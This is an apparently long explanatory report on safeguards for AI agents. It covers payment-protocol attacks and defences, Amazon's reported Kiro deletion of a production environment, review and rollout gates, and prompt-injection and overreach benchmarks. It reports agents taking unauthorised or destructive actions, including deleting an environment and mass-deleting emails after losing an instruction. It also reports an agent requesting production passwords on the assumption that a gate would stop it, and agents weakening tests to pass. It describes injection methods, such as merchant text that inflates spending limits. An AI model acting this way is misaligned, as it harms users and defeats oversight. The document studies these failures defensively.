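Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which runs mostly on simple comparisons. It handles the three attacks separately.

A-VIP protects payment details by preventing the agent from naming the customer. The agent supplies only a session number, and the credential provider uses it to identify the customer. The provider then issues a single-use token tied to that session, order and merchant. An instruction to fetch someone else's card has no effect because the agent cannot ask for it.

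To detect altered orders, A-VIP keeps a copy of each listing as the agent displayed it. It rejects an order if an item or price does not match the copy, the quantity exceeds the request, the total is wrong, or the payee is not the merchant that displayed the product. In the tests, these checks blocked every type of altered order and no legitimate orders. But they assume that the shopping agent's software records the listings accurately, a stronger assumption than AP2 makes.

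The same checks accepted all 68 orders in which a merchant's claim had steered the agent to a more expensive product. To catch these, A-VIP requires the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request. This rule flagged all 68 orders, but it also flagged all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user had stated no budget. It flagged none of the 8 legitimate requests with a budget. Stating a budget therefore avoids unnecessary confirmations, but it probably also lets a merchant steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget.

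The confirmation works only if the user reads it, and it doesn't catch a promoted product that costs no more than the alternatives. A dishonest merchant could match the lowest price and still win the sale with a false claim.

A-VIP also scans listings for suspicious text, but this scanner performed much worse than the comparisons. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a stress test. Two language models that could see its verdicts and reword their attacks got 79% of the order-altering instructions past it.

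### A $50 request and an $80 limit

When the user is absent, the limits are the main protection, so an attacker may try to influence them. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on their own test system in *Beyond the Mandate*. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. The merchant's terms state that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80 at checkout. The agent drafts an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no list of payees. A second model is supposed to object when a draft exceeds the user's request, but it accepts the merchant's explanation because someone loosened its instructions in an earlier software release.

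The trusted surface shows that the maximum is $80 and that no payee limit is set, but labels both as checkout headroom. The user signs, the merchant then prices the same camera at $80, and the agent buys it with a mandate that passes every check.

The screen at Bybit displayed the wrong transaction, whereas here it displays the right amount with a misleading explanation, so readable signing alone would not have helped. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state plainly when any payee is allowed, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. For the last check, the surface needs a copy of the $50 limit that did not pass through the agent, which the user could type in before the agent drafts anything.

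The demonstration comes from a wider study that catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk. Four further demonstrations covered the rest of the eight:

| What goes wrong | Condition that allows it | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A merchant uses tools reserved for the credential provider | Several parties share a tool server that does not check who is calling | Sign each call with the caller's identity and role |
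| One merchant obtains a payment token meant for another's customer | The credential provider stores all merchants' tokens together without separating them | Tie each token to one merchant |
| The purchase runs under the older, weaker version of AP2 | The agent accepts an approximate match when it identifies the protocol | Require an exact match and otherwise stop |
| A stolen card avoids an extra identity check | The credential provider believes risk information written by the agent | Accept only signed risk information from an approved source |

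All four depend on how a company sets up the system. In the last one, the reference code also departs from the specification. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects the risk information, but in the reference code the agent fills it in and can change it.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so the study cannot show how many real systems have these faults. It also reports no success rates for the demonstrations. The risk ratings are expert judgments. Eight other people applied the same scoring method and reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that the method gives consistent answers, but not that the attacks are likely.

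### Bugs in the reference code and gaps in the specification

Developers often start from reference code, so its mistakes can spread. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, audited the reference code for version 0.2 and found 14 flaws that do not depend on which model runs the agent. Louck confirmed one on a running system and established the others by analysing the code.

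Three flaws occur only in the Python version, and the Go version handles the same points correctly. In one, the merchant's tools answer callers who have not proved their identity. In another, the check that a certificate comes from a trusted source passes when the list of trusted sources is empty, although it should fail.

Eight flaws occur in both versions or in code they share. One lets two simultaneous requests redeem the same payment token, which execution grants are designed to prevent. When Louck tested this kind of flaw with two server processes, both requests succeeded in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between checking the token and marking it as used. When the requests were perfectly synchronized, both succeeded in every trial. This never happened with a single process, so a developer who tests on one machine could easily miss the bug.

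The remaining three are gaps in the specification, so correct code would not close them. According to Louck, AP2 does not require anyone to verify that an email address belongs to the user making the request, does not ensure that the one-time numbers used to prevent replays are fresh, and does not enforce limits on payees. The payee check rejected every redirected payment in the test described above, so it works when a mandate contains a payee list, but a mandate may omit the list.

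These findings call for action by different people:

| Problem | Who can fix it |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens that two requests can redeem, tools that do not check the caller | Programmers who maintain the code |
| Shared token stores, unsigned risk information | Companies that deploy AP2 |
| Optional payee limits, one-time numbers that may be stale | FIDO, by changing the specification |
| Merchants' claims that mislead the agent | Model developers in part, and users who set tight limits |

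A stricter AP2, implemented flawlessly, would solve every problem except the last. Signatures could cover more of the process, such as the listings the agent read, and investigators could then compare a merchant's claims with its actual stock. But a signature on a false listing would prove only that the merchant wrote it.

### What the records establish in a dispute

AP2's documentation presents accountability as one of the protocol's main purposes. It lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the bank and several intermediaries as candidates to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. AP2 does not specify which of them should bear it, but is intended to supply evidence that helps payment networks settle accountability and liability.

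Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, similarly argues that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information about what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and also contributed it to FIDO. It is meant to give banks and merchants evidence of these facts that they can check without relying on one company's private logs.

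The signed records can answer those questions fairly well, but they leave others open:

| Question | What the records establish |
| --- | --- |
| Did the terms change after approval? | Yes or no, by comparing fingerprints |
| Did the agent exceed its limits? | Yes or no, for the limits in the mandate |
| Did the user approve? | The user's key, or the agent provider's key, signed |
| Did the user understand the limits? | Nothing directly |
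| Why did the agent choose this product? | Nothing |

In the camera case, the records would favour the merchant. They contain a valid mandate for up to $80 and a purchase at $80, while the user's request for $50 exists only in a conversation with the agent. AP2 would have made it easier to prove that the user agreed and harder for the user to get the money back. A user who wants protection should keep that conversation, and a fair dispute process would have to consider it.

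The evidence may also be hard to assemble. The merchant or the agent may hold the Checkout Mandate, the payment companies or the agent may hold the Payment Mandate, and the specification leaves their retention and retrieval to others. Aviv and colleagues add that for a marketplace purchase, the records may name only the marketplace, even though a smaller seller set the price and shipped the goods.

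Evidence is also more useful when someone can reverse the payment. After a dispute, a card network can usually take the money back from the merchant. AP2 also has a sample that pays in cryptocurrency, where no card network can do this. The user might then have records of exactly who approved what but, like Bybit, have no one who can return the money.

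## Deploying software: Amazon's review of changes made with AI

Deploying software means putting a new version into production, where customers use it. A team can often reverse a bad deployment by restoring the old version, so companies both check changes before release and prepare ways to limit and undo any damage afterwards. In December 2025 an AI agent at Amazon appears to have made a change in production without the review such changes normally need.

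### The interruption of December 2025

Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China in mid-December. The Financial Times reported on the cause in February 2026. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention.

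Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring a role (the set of permissions given to a person or program). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

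The two accounts differ more about blame than about events, and Amazon's statement gives no other version of what Kiro did. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* connects them by reporting that significant changes normally needed approval from several people, but Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, which were broad enough that the deletion did not trigger this review. If that is right, Amazon had a suitable gate but not complete mediation. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the request goes to the engineer running the agent, so it could not replace approval from several people.

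Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but permissions that were tolerable when only people held them can become dangerous when agents hold them too. An engineer may have an excessive permission for years without using it, while an agent trying to finish a task may use whatever works, as PocketOS's agent did with the token it found.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore did not deny that a second incident had occurred.

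### What Amazon required afterwards

Amazon confirmed one new rule in its February statement, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. It is also unclear whether the peer approves each change or only a period of access, during which the agent could still do anything the role permits. If the peer had to approve one exact action, as with an execution grant, they would at least see that the action was a deletion.

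In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written in an email that he planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The reports of senior sign-off are disputed.

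Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower denial, which says it is inaccurate to suggest these engineers now need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. That denial would be consistent with requiring sign-off on some AI-assisted changes. The public evidence doesn't show whether Amazon planned the rule and dropped it, applied it in part, or never intended it.

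NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes another measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. As described, these rules applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, so Amazon's denial does not contradict them.

A general rule also fits Amazon's explanation of the incidents. Amazon said that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A gate that applied only to AI-written code would have missed that incident. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, an early draft of a meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone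 deleted the reference before the meeting. The draft covered a longer period than Amazon's statement, so both can be accurate.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the team running Kiro's servers was using by August to investigate production alarms. In one case the agent gave a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data and that the team can gate the rest. This division of work is sensible, though a single call can delete an environment.

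### The gates between a code change and production

Under the usual procedure, an agent or engineer writes a change on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and opens a pull request, which proposes merging it into the main version. The change then passes several gates:

| Gate | What it observes | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected branch, which accepts changes only through pull requests | Who submitted the change, and whether the required checks passed | Whether the change is any good |
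| Required reviewers | The diff and the author's description | Effects that depend on other code, settings or live data |
| Automated tests | The results of the cases someone wrote | Every other case |
| Approval to deploy | The version, the target environment and the test results | How the version behaves with real users |
| Release to a small share of users | Live error rates and response times | Faults that are rare, delayed or produce no error |
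| Automatic rollback | The same live measurements, during and after the release | Effects that outlast the faulty version |

Suppose an agent rewrites how an online shop calculates delivery charges, and the new code charges nothing for deliveries to islands. The reviewer may miss this if the list of islands is in a file outside the diff. The tests pass if none uses an island address. In production every order goes through, so the error rate doesn't change, and the shop loses money until someone checks its delivery income. A live check on the average delivery charge might catch the fault sooner, if someone had thought to add one.

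Two of these gates need extra care when an agent writes the code. If the agent submits changes under its own account, the engineer who instructed it may count as an independent reviewer, so one person acts as both author and reviewer. An agent that can edit the tests can make a failing test pass by weakening it. Changes to tests and deployment settings therefore need stricter review than ordinary code, for the same reason that the invoice agent must not edit the payee list.

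All these gates apply only to changes that go through the repository. Someone with direct access to production can delete an environment without opening a pull request, which is why Amazon's new rule was about access.

### Gradual release

Amazon also said in its statement on the March incidents that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Gradual release limits the impact of an error by giving a new version to a small share of users first and expanding the release only if measurements stay normal.

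Consider a service that handles a million requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail. A new version has a bug that makes another 2% fail. If the team holds each stage for half an hour, the bug does this much damage in each:

| Share of users with the new version | Requests to the new version | Failures caused by the bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 5,000 |
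| 100% | 500,000 | 10,000 |

In the first stage, the team would expect about 5 failures but gets about 105, so an automatic check can stop the release after the bug has caused 100 failures instead of 10,000. Each expansion is a small commit point with its own gate, which uses evidence no reviewer could have had, from running the new version on real requests. The drawback is that the bug has to affect the first users before the check can protect the rest.

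This works much less well for rare faults. If a bug affects a share p of requests, the chance that it occurs at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A bug that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of causing a failure in the first stage. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 requests, or 30 hours at 1% of users. By then the service would also have had about 300 ordinary failures, and the few caused by the bug would not stand out.

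Waiting longer doesn't reveal a fault that appears only under conditions that have not yet arisen. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts Microsoft's initial explanation of its November 2026 outage. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365, and the fix contained a bug that locked up the servers only under a certain type of load. The bug was in production worldwide for over three months. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

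Automatic rollback restores the old version when the measurements get worse, which limits how long the faulty version can do damage. If that version has already emailed 1% of the customers, rollback can't unsend those emails.

### Changes that a team can't release gradually

**A destructive database migration** changes the structure of stored data and loses some of it, for example by deleting a column. The old and new versions of the software usually share one database, so the deletion affects all users at once, even if only 1% have the new version. Rolling back the software can make things worse, because the old version relies on the deleted column.

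Developers can avoid most of this by splitting the migration:

1. Add the new column and leave the old one in place.
2. Have the software write to both, and copy the existing data across.
3. Move users gradually to a version that reads the new column.
4. Stop using the old column, and wait.
5. Delete it.

The team can reverse every step before the last. Deleting the column is still a single commit point, but by then the team has evidence that nothing needs it. A backup or a delay like Railway's can also protect against a mistake at that step.

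A published package is code that other developers download and build into their software. The publisher can withdraw a faulty version from the public registry, but not from machines that have already copied it. The publisher also cannot limit the first release to a chosen 1% of users. It can offer a trial version to volunteers, but they may not use the package as everyone else does. If the package contains a password by mistake, even one download may expose it. These releases therefore depend more on the checks made beforehand.

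When an agent deletes an environment, as Kiro reportedly did, a rollback can't work until someone rebuilds the environment, because the old version has nowhere to run. Running separate copies in different regions limits the damage, and at AWS the interruption affected only one region.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Careful review before release takes time, and agents have increased the amount of code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month.

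| | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

AI probably does not account for the whole increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, the main estimate is that AI increased an individual developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

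The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The company therefore seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. It kept up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of changes, and those reviews never returned to their earlier speed.

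*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in comments in a wider survey of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use got a human review, both in early 2024 and later, and the rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

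The second decline suggests that a large volume of AI-written code also reduces the attention people give to other changes. But there are other possible explanations. Automated reviewers may now make the minor comments that people used to make, and some of the changes counted as human work were probably written with AI that left no trace.

A requirement for human approval can still be formally met when reviewers stop paying attention, because they can approve a change without reading it. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, told The Register that having a person in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* links his view to the normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become routine.

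Counting output can hide the problem. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", although it also says that they have correlated well with results. The number of reviews is a particularly poor guide here because a silent approval counts as much as an hour of careful reading.

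### What a flat revert rate supports

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly while human review declined. After allowing for how busy developers were, they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a surge of faults that people noticed and quickly undid. It does not show that the lost reviews had been useless, or that the AI reviewers were as good as people, because the models improved during the study and better code could have offset worse review.

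If the share of changes that need reverting stays at 1%, tripling the number of changes triples the number of reverts, and the people who respond to incidents have to deal with all of them. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

Many faults never lead to a revert. Judged by reverts alone, the change that caused Microsoft's bug would have counted as a success for more than three months. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company in the study, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. The study did not establish whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones, because its test for follow-up fixes covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 14 days.

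The revert rate also doesn't measure severity. A change that misspells a button counts the same as one that breaks checkout. A migration that destroys customer records may not count at all, because the team may see no point in reverting the code when that would not bring the records back. So the measure is least informative about irreversible changes, for which review before release matters most.

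A company could test its reviewers by inserting known faults into a sample of pull requests, as Anthropic did with commands in its study of testers, and counting how many they catch before the merge. It would have to include some destructive migrations among the faults and block all the altered pull requests from deployment.

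## Model refusals and commit-point gates tested against the same attacks

When an agent's actions pass through a gate, two safeguards have to fail before it does harm. The model has to attempt the dangerous action, and the gate has to let it through:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(miss | attempt)

The second factor is the chance that the gate misses an action the model attempts. An action that bypasses the gate, such as a payment from a script with its own key, counts as a miss. If a model attempts a forbidden payment in 5% of attacks and the gate misses 10% of those attempts, the payment goes through in 0.5% of attacks. Training a model to refuse lowers the first factor, and a better gate lowers the second.

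### Why the two failure rates are not independent

It is tempting to take the model's failure rate from one test and the gate's from another and multiply them. This works only if the gate does as well on the actions the model actually attempts as it did in its own test. Often it won't, because the cases that mislead the model are also hard for the gate. Suppose that an agent faces 100 attacks, most of them crude:

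| | Crude attacks | Persuasive attacks | All attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model attempts the action | 1% | 60% | 6.9% |
| Gate would miss the action | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Harmful actions that go through | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.05 |

Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate of about 0.7 harmful actions. The actual number is more than four times as high because nearly all the attempts come from the persuasive attacks, which the gate handles badly.

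How often the agent and the gate fail on the same attacks depends on what evidence the gate uses. Persuasive text in an invoice can't affect a payee list or Claude Code's classifier, because neither receives it. But the agent and the classifier both rely on the user's request, so an ambiguous request can cause errors in both.

A model may also take more risks because it expects something else to stop it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave models simulated tools and requests they should refuse. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help bypass security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. A gate blocked the requests in that run, but they would have succeeded without it.

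This is a single example, and the wider results don't show that gates make models careless. The six models attempted forbidden calls about as often with blocking as without it, although the test could have missed a difference of less than 10 to 13 percentage points. The models also weren't told about the gate beforehand, so a denied call was their first sign of it.

Some gates change the first factor directly. For example, auto mode's warnings about suspicious tool results can lead the model to attempt fewer harmful actions.

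### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran the same attacks against agents with and without a gate. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not had access to, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as leaked data, fraud or stolen login details.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a gate | Attacks that succeeded with a gate |
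| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |

The gates helped most with the model that was most vulnerable to the attacks. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 without Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic check on Codex's actions, and 42 with it, a reduction of about 69%. For the three Claude models, 0.09% corresponds to about 2 successes in 2,160 runs, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Two attempts are too few to estimate a miss rate, so the test is weak evidence of how good auto mode is.

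The Claude models without a gate also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. On these figures, a company using GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained more protection by switching to one of the Claude models than by turning on Auto-review.

The comparison between the two companies' products is less reliable than the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its gate, which used the same model and attacks. Codex and Claude Code are different programs, and Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. It also connected both products to the browser through its own software, so the test excluded the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. This may have affected the results, because the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

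Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The test may have been harder for the newer Claude models if they share Opus 4.7's weaknesses, or easier if Anthropic had since trained those weaknesses away. Nobody tuned the attacks on the models and gates being tested, which a determined attacker would do.

### What zero successes can exclude

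A perfect score does not mean that the true success rate is zero. After n independent trials without a success, the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If all 720 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the bound would be 4.1%. So Claude Code in auto mode might be vulnerable to as many as one in 25 new scenarios of the same kind and still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

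According to VentureBeat, a single attack through a graphical interface on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have passed 78.6% after eight, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was still 57.1%, so repeated attempts helped attackers even when safeguards were in place.

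The 4.1% bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked against auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent from stopping harmful code that was already running.

The near-zero rate without a gate also depends on the attacks. In a browser test in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 system card, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards. The rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5, a more capable model, so greater capability does not guarantee greater resistance. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, but only with auto mode on.

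Adding a safeguard does not always help much. In Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Attack tests leave out the kind of mistake that destroyed PocketOS's data. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina published a benchmark of agents doing things their users had not authorised (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a test of whether the agent carried it out, and a list of actions the instruction does not permit.

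In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The agent only needed permission to read the forum.

Zhang and colleagues left actions beyond the agents' authority technically possible, so the study measures only the first factor in the formula. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but did not watch the agent's actions. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, the software that runs a model as an agent. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. It was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%).

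Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations known to tempt agents, so the 19.2% is not a rate for ordinary use. Malicious text appeared in 118 of the 286 tasks, but these attacks do not explain the result. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut, and in 17.6% of runs with malicious text.

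The violation rate also doesn't measure harm, since more than a third of the violations occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct safety or privacy harm. But the judge checked only for actions listed in advance, so it would have missed any other violation.

How much harm a gate would prevent depends on which of these actions it recognises. In the tester study, Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. If it missed the same share here, 2.1% of runs would end in an unauthorised action. In AmPermBench, its miss rate on the ambiguous requests that reached it was 70.3%, which would raise the figure here to 13.5%. The tasks differ, so neither figure is a forecast, but the forum reply and many other actions in this study are closer to the ambiguous kind.

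Agents that asked the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking still may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which real users often fail to do.

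Two May 2026 studies of coding agents suggest that the software around a model can matter more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions outside the task. The rate of such actions was 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks and attributed 56.1% of the variation to the agent framework.

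In the October study, however, the three frameworks differed by less than two percentage points. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same way to ask the user, while Qu and colleagues tested products that handle permission differently.

### An instruction that an agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without approval.

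The same approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited context. The agent lost her instruction during compaction. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she told it three times to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

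When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply does not disprove her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction.

A gate would have kept the rule outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it. If the agent's credential had allowed it only to read mail, it could have suggested deletions but not made them. Holding each deletion until Yue approved it would also have worked, as long as she read the requests. The weeks of testing were poor evidence that the instruction would hold, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. A rule on the delete tool works the same way in an inbox of any size, so the same tests would have been better evidence about it.

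The mail service may have limited the damage. Archived mail remains available, and most services keep trashed mail for a time before permanently deleting it, so the trash is a form of staging.

### Refusing in words and refusing in tool calls

Yue's agent forgot a rule, but a model can also refuse a request in conversation and carry out the same request when it has tools. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026 in fields such as finance, law and medicine. All six sometimes refused in their final answer after making the forbidden tool call. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made such a call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words.

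Some of these models may have looked up the data and then decided not to reveal it. Refusing that late would still keep the data from the user, but it would not stop a payment or a deletion, which takes effect when the call runs.

The system prompt had a large influence on whether the models avoided forbidden calls:

| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 80% | 31% |
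| Reminder to check authorisation and privacy | 95% | 73% |
| Encouragement to use tools | 74% | 16% |

Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are low partly because, in most fields, the test counted any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data as forbidden.

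With the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data. The reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

Later studies looked for the cause in open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five models matching requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the matching version with tools. The versions with tools also named the tool to use, so part of the difference may come from the wording.

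Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the user's request the same and changed the instructions around it in steps. A system prompt describing the model as an agent had little effect on refusals. Making the relevant tools available reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions told the model to answer in words. When the instructions also told the model to carry out the request, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points compared with ordinary chat. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%.

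Models with tools still recognised harm. Rodríguez and colleagues could read from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but it took a stronger signal of harm to produce a refusal than it did without tools. Gupta and colleagues found a related signal that was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Better recognition of harmful requests may therefore not be enough, and developers may need to train models on tool calls themselves.

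These results may not hold for newer commercial models. The open models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the best models in the Trajectory Labs test rarely failed even without a gate. But that test used injected instructions, and a model that resists those may still comply with harmful requests from the user, which these studies used.

### Harms that only a refusal can prevent

Because the model has the whole conversation, it can detect harm that no single tool call reveals. For example, collecting someone's home address, daily routine and children's school from public websites may require only permitted page views. A gate that checks each call separately would allow them all, but a model can detect that the user is preparing to stalk someone.

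A model can also refuse before the agent takes any step. If the agent starts a job and a gate blocks the last call, it may already have read private files or left a system half changed.

Some harms have no commit point at which a gate could act. If a user asks which medicines to combine to hurt someone and the model answers, no tool runs, and the harm comes from what the user does with the answer. A developer could treat displaying the answer as the commit point and check the text with an output filter. But the answer contains nothing like an account number that the filter could compare with a list, and the same facts may be appropriate for a nurse. Whether to show the answer depends on its meaning and context, which the model is better placed to judge than a fixed rule.

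Refusal also covers actions that bypass a gate. If a model declines to write a script for a fraudulent payment, the refusal prevents that payment even if the company left the bank's key where the model could use it.

### Why refusals are hard to audit

Despite these advantages, a model's behaviour can change with details that should not matter. Qu and colleagues compared coding tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. The rate of unauthorised actions in Claude Code was 0.0% with this statement and 17.1% without it. A developer who tested only with the statement could have concluded that the agent never took unauthorised actions.

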